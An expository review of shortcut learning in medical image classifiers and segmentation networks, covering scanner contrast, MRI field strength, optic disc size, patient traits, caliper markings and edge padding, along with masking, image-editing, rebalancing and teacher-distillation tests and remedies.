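The contrast and sharpness of an X-ray depend on the machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested whether these properties alone could identify the COVID-19 patients in a dataset.

They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. Because no image showed disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast. They trained a sharpness detector the same way. They then tested both detectors on images of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectors scored close to 0.5 on the original images, as expected, and separated the two groups perfectly after the researchers altered one group's images.

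On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detector separated patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about the disease. On three other collections, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on test images from COVIDx but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. One trained on the single-source hospital collection scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. This is good evidence that shortcuts produced much of the perfect score, although there may have been shortcuts other than contrast and sharpness. Cropping the images to the lungs would not solve the problem, because the lungs have the same contrast and sharpness as the rest of the image.

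Scanner settings can have the same effect in MRI. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell slices of breast scans that contained a tumour from slices that did not. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer both reached an accuracy of 0.99 on validation images with the same link, but only 0.52 and 0.55 on test images without it. The networks had labelled slices by scanner, although people cannot see the difference between the two kinds of image. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

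Tumour masks would probably only partly prevent a segmentation network from using scanner strength as a shortcut. The network has to learn what a tumour looks like to outline one, but if no 3-tesla training slice contains a tumour, it can also learn to mark nothing on 3-tesla scans. It would then miss every tumour in a hospital's 3-tesla scans.

### The wrong feature in the right place

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the disc with the size of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but a large disc alone does not.

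In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained a DenseNet-121 on photographs with everything except the disc removed. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a network trained on whole photographs. By the usual reasoning, this network used the right evidence, because its training photographs showed only the disc.

The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in photographs of either the glaucoma patients or the healthy ones, but not both. With the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUROC reached 1.0. The network had evidently learned to treat a larger visible disc as a sign of glaucoma. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of tissue that the network had not seen in training, so size may not explain the whole effect. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training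 data.

A saliency map could not reveal this fault, because it would highlight the disc whether the network compared the cup with the disc or measured only the disc. Training with a mask of the disc could not correct the fault either, but a mask of the cup might, because the network would then have to find the cup's edge.

### Age, sex and other patient traits

Patient traits can predict a diagnosis without any image. Sourget and colleagues gave a simple model only each patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. On PadChest, its AUROC was 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for fluid around the lung, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network that can estimate these details from an X-ray can therefore perform moderately well without learning anything about disease.

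Age and sex affect many parts of the body, so a radiologist has no single area to exclude. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) reports that skin classifiers used patients' age and skin colour, which a network can estimate from body hair, for example. The same hair can therefore be both an artefact on the lesion and a clue to the patient's age.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) measured how sex affects the detection of fluid around the lung in CheXpert images. The researchers selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. A ResNet-18 with standard training had an AUROC of 0.79 on both the ordinary test set and one where sex and disease were unrelated. On a test set where the link was reversed, its AUROC fell to 0.46. A model that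 recognised only sex would have scored 0.05 there, so this network had also learned something about the disease.

Some patient traits are weaker shortcuts than scanner settings. When Won and colleagues drew all the training slices with tumours from one ethnic group and all those without tumours from another, test accuracy was 0.72 for the ResNet and 0.71 for the transformer, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 after training on a random sample of 150 patients.

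### Segmentation networks learn shortcuts too

*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a shortcut can affect whether a segmentation network outlines an organ at all, even though no marker can supply the outline itself.

Researchers trained a network on 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. Staff who take the images freeze the picture, type a label and place calipers, small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. A network that outlines organs during a live scan has to work before the calipers appear. When the researchers digitally removed the text and calipers from the test images, the Dice coefficient fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for the fetal head and from 0.76 to 0.72 for the mother's cervix.

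Digitally removing text and calipers from an image can leave traces that disturb a network, so videos of 110 real examinations provide better evidence. Lin and colleagues compared the network's outlines on the same frozen picture before and after staff added the text and calipers. An unaffected network would draw the same outline both times, for a Dice coefficient of 1. The average coefficient was 0.89 for the head and 0.82 for the cervix. After training on images without text and calipers, it rose to 0.98 and 0.97, respectively.

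The second shortcut came from the design of the network and the framing of the photographs. Image networks often add a border of zeros so that their filters can be applied at the edge. If every pixel in an image has the value 9, a filter that averages 3 by 3 blocks of pixels gives 9 in the middle, 6 at an edge, where three of the nine values are zeros, and 4 in a corner, where five are. The filter's output therefore indicates how close a pixel is to the edge. Photographers usually centre the lesion, so pixels near the edge are nearly always healthy skin, and the network can learn to mark them all as background.

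A U-Net trained on ordinary skin photographs outlined lesions less accurately the closer they were to the image border. Researchers found this by cutting each test photograph into quarters and keeping one at random, which left many lesions at the edge. Training on randomly cropped photographs removed the problem. Fewer than 15% of the papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping.

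In both cases, the network fails to mark something that is there. If a rule then diagnoses the patient by counting diseased pixels, it will miss the disease.

### Testing by hiding the lesion

If a network can still recognise a disease when the diseased organ is hidden, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues tested for this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and five diseases.

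1. Software outlines the lungs.
2. The researchers make four altered copies of the collection. Two hide the lungs, either along their outline or with a box, and two hide everything else in the same two ways.
3. They train one network on the original images and one on each altered copy.
4. They test every network on every version.

If a model's AUROC stays well above 0.5 with the lungs hidden, the model is probably using a shortcut. Covering the lungs with boxes is a stricter test than masking them along their outlines, because an outline mask preserves the shape of the lungs and leaves the heart visible.

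Networks trained and tested on images with the lungs blocked out by boxes had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every disease, and about 0.85 or more for fluid around the lung. These scores were higher than those of a model that used only birth year, sex and view, so those factors do not fully explain them. A radiology resident with five years of experience found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

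These results show only that PadChest contains shortcuts. The network trained on whole X-rays provides evidence that an ordinary network uses them, because it did better for all five diseases on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. For three of the diseases, including pneumonia, its score with only the lungs visible was close to or below 0.5. The unfamiliar look of masked images may explain part of this drop. Some useful evidence, such as fluid at the edge of the lung, may also lie just outside the lung outline.

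The networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63 in an external test on whole images from ChestX-ray14, so most of what they had learned applied only to PadChest.

This test requires the developer to know where the evidence should be, but not what the shortcut is. It can detect unexpected cues, including differences in contrast and patient traits, because these remain visible outside the hidden area. It cannot detect a shortcut inside that area. With the optic disc hidden, the glaucoma networks scored 0.58 and 0.44, close to chance, so the dataset would have passed the test.

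### Testing by adding one finding

Swapping only the side markers between COVID-19 images measured the effect of that one cue. *RoentMod* makes it possible to measure the effect of a single disease in the same way.

1. A developer takes a real X-ray with no findings and types a prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass".
2. The image generator returns the same chest with a mass added.
3. The classifier being tested processes both versions.
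4. The developer compares its predictions for findings that the prompt did not mention.

The predictions for those other findings should barely change. If adding a mass also raises the predicted probability of a hernia, the classifier is probably using general signs of illness as a shortcut.

*RoentMod* tested four public classifiers, and irrelevant findings changed the predictions of all four. Because the classifiers use different scales, the paper compared them by converting each prediction to a percentile among all the predictions for that finding. Ark+, a recent foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

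Two radiologists checked 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. But the generator has its own shortcuts and often adds an enlarged heart when the edit was meant to add something else. This happened in 35% to 50% of the edits for most other findings, and in 92% of the edits for fluid in the lungs. If the tested model then raises its prediction for an enlarged heart, it may be correct. Before developers can interpret the test, they need radiologists to count these accidental findings.

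The generator's style could also affect the predictions. Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detector on a mix of real X-rays and X-rays made by RoentGen, the generator on which *RoentMod* is built. The AUROC was 0.05, which means the detector separated the two groups as well as it would with an AUROC of 0.95, but with the ranking reversed. *RoentMod* starts from a real X-ray, so its images may differ less from real ones. Saliency maps for one of the classifiers also highlighted the added finding. A useful control would be to process an X-ray with a prompt that adds nothing and check that the predictions stay the same.

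The developer has to choose which findings to add, and the generator has to be able to draw them. The team tried eight findings, but not pneumothorax or chest drains. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a different image generator to add artefacts to skin photographs one at a time.

### Testing by comparing patients with and without the cue

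A developer who already suspects a cue can test for it without editing images. Somebody labels a sample of test images for the cue, and the developer compares the network's sensitivity in diseased patients with and without it. A large gap suggests a shortcut. Researchers found the chest drain shortcut this way.

But a gap in sensitivity can have causes other than a shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added faint noise to half of their test images as an artificial cue. Even networks that had never trained on noisy images had a sensitivity gap between noisy and clean images, of 0.13 for pneumothorax and 0.41 for skin cancer, because noise hides fine texture. The gap for chest drains may also have another cause.

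There are two ways to tell these explanations apart. One is to compare the gap with that of a network trained on data where the cue and the disease are unrelated. The other is to check whether the cue makes the network more confident that healthy patients are ill. A shortcut should have this effect, but a cue that only makes images harder to read should not.

### Remedies that use no marked regions

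If the training images have labels for the cue, the developer can rebalance the training set by repeating the images in which the cue and the disease do not go together. When Müller and Berens repeated their images of women with fluid and men without it, the AUROC on the reversed test set rose from 0.46 to 0.84. JTT, which trains the model twice, aims at the same effect without cue labels.

After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex 67% of the time from the internal values the network used for the diagnosis, down from 85%. Adding a penalty for any statistical link between the part of the network that predicts disease and the part that predicts sex reduced this to 54%, close to chance, but the AUROC was almost the same, at 0.85. Both methods need a label for the cue on every training image, and hospitals routinely record sex but seldom record hair or chest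 drains.

#### Training on edited images

The *RoentMod* team trained a DenseNet-121 on 136,000 synthetic X-rays and real ones from 20,000 NIH patients. The generator drew chests with no findings and then added one finding at a time, so a network could no longer rely on diseases' tendency to occur together. For findings that might have appeared by accident, the team used the share of images in which radiologists saw them as the label. For example, if radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 40% of the images with an added hernia, each of those images would be labeled 0.4 for enlarged heart.

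The table compares the AUROC of this network with that of a public network of the same design trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
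| Hernia | 0.82 → 0.92 | not labelled | 0.78 → 0.90 |
| Mass | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

The network relied less on shortcuts but developed a milder fault. Because each edit added only one finding, the network learned to underestimate the probability of other findings when one was present.

It is hard to say how much of the gain in AUROC came from removing shortcuts. RoentGen had learned from the X-rays and reports of a Boston hospital, so its images gave the new network information that the comparison network never had. Ark+, which trained on several large collections of real X-rays, did better than the new network on PadChest for every finding except hernia.

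Developers using this method do not need to know which findings act as shortcuts for others, but they must list the findings in advance and have radiologists check the edits. Editing findings would not address a difference in contrast between hospitals.

#### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

The method that Boland and colleagues propose needs a small set of images without the shortcut.

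1. The developer selects a fifth of the training images, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and no shortcut.
2. A first network, the teacher, trains on these images alone.
3. A second network, the student, trains on the rest, shortcut included.
4. Linear probes at several depths of both networks predict the disease, and the student's loss grows when its probes disagree with the teacher's.

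The last step, called distillation, works because shortcuts make a network confident too early. Suppose that halfway through the network, the teacher's probe gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumothorax, while the student's gives 99% because the student has detected a shortcut. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.46. If the student's probe gave 65%, the penalty would be 0.005.

The researchers added artificial shortcuts to every diseased CheXpert image in the student's training set. In the test set, the shortcut was equally common among patients with and without a pneumothorax. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, and "clean" means no training image had an added shortcut.

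| Added shortcut | AUROC: standard | With teacher | Clean | Sensitivity gap: standard | With teacher | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.131 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| Square in a random place | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.991 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

With standard training, the network found every pneumothorax in images with noise and none in images without it. The teacher brought AUROC close to that of clean training in all three cases, but the gap for noise was still 0.377, so this remedy also works less well against a cue spread over the whole image. On X-rays without added cues from another hospital, the students scored 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.74 after clean training. Students that matched the teacher only at the final output did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.61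 to 0.68 on the first test.

The main comparisons omit the teacher's score, so readers cannot tell how much the student gained from the larger dataset and how much it copied from the teacher.

The developer has to know the shortcut well enough to exclude it from the teacher's images. The student did noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square remained in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images, though a randomly placed square did no harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues have so far tested only artificial shortcuts. Their clean X-rays were ordinary CheXpert images without added squares or noise, so they presumably still showed chest drains, which the student could have learned to rely on. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the teacher's images for drains, which is far less work than checking the whole collection.
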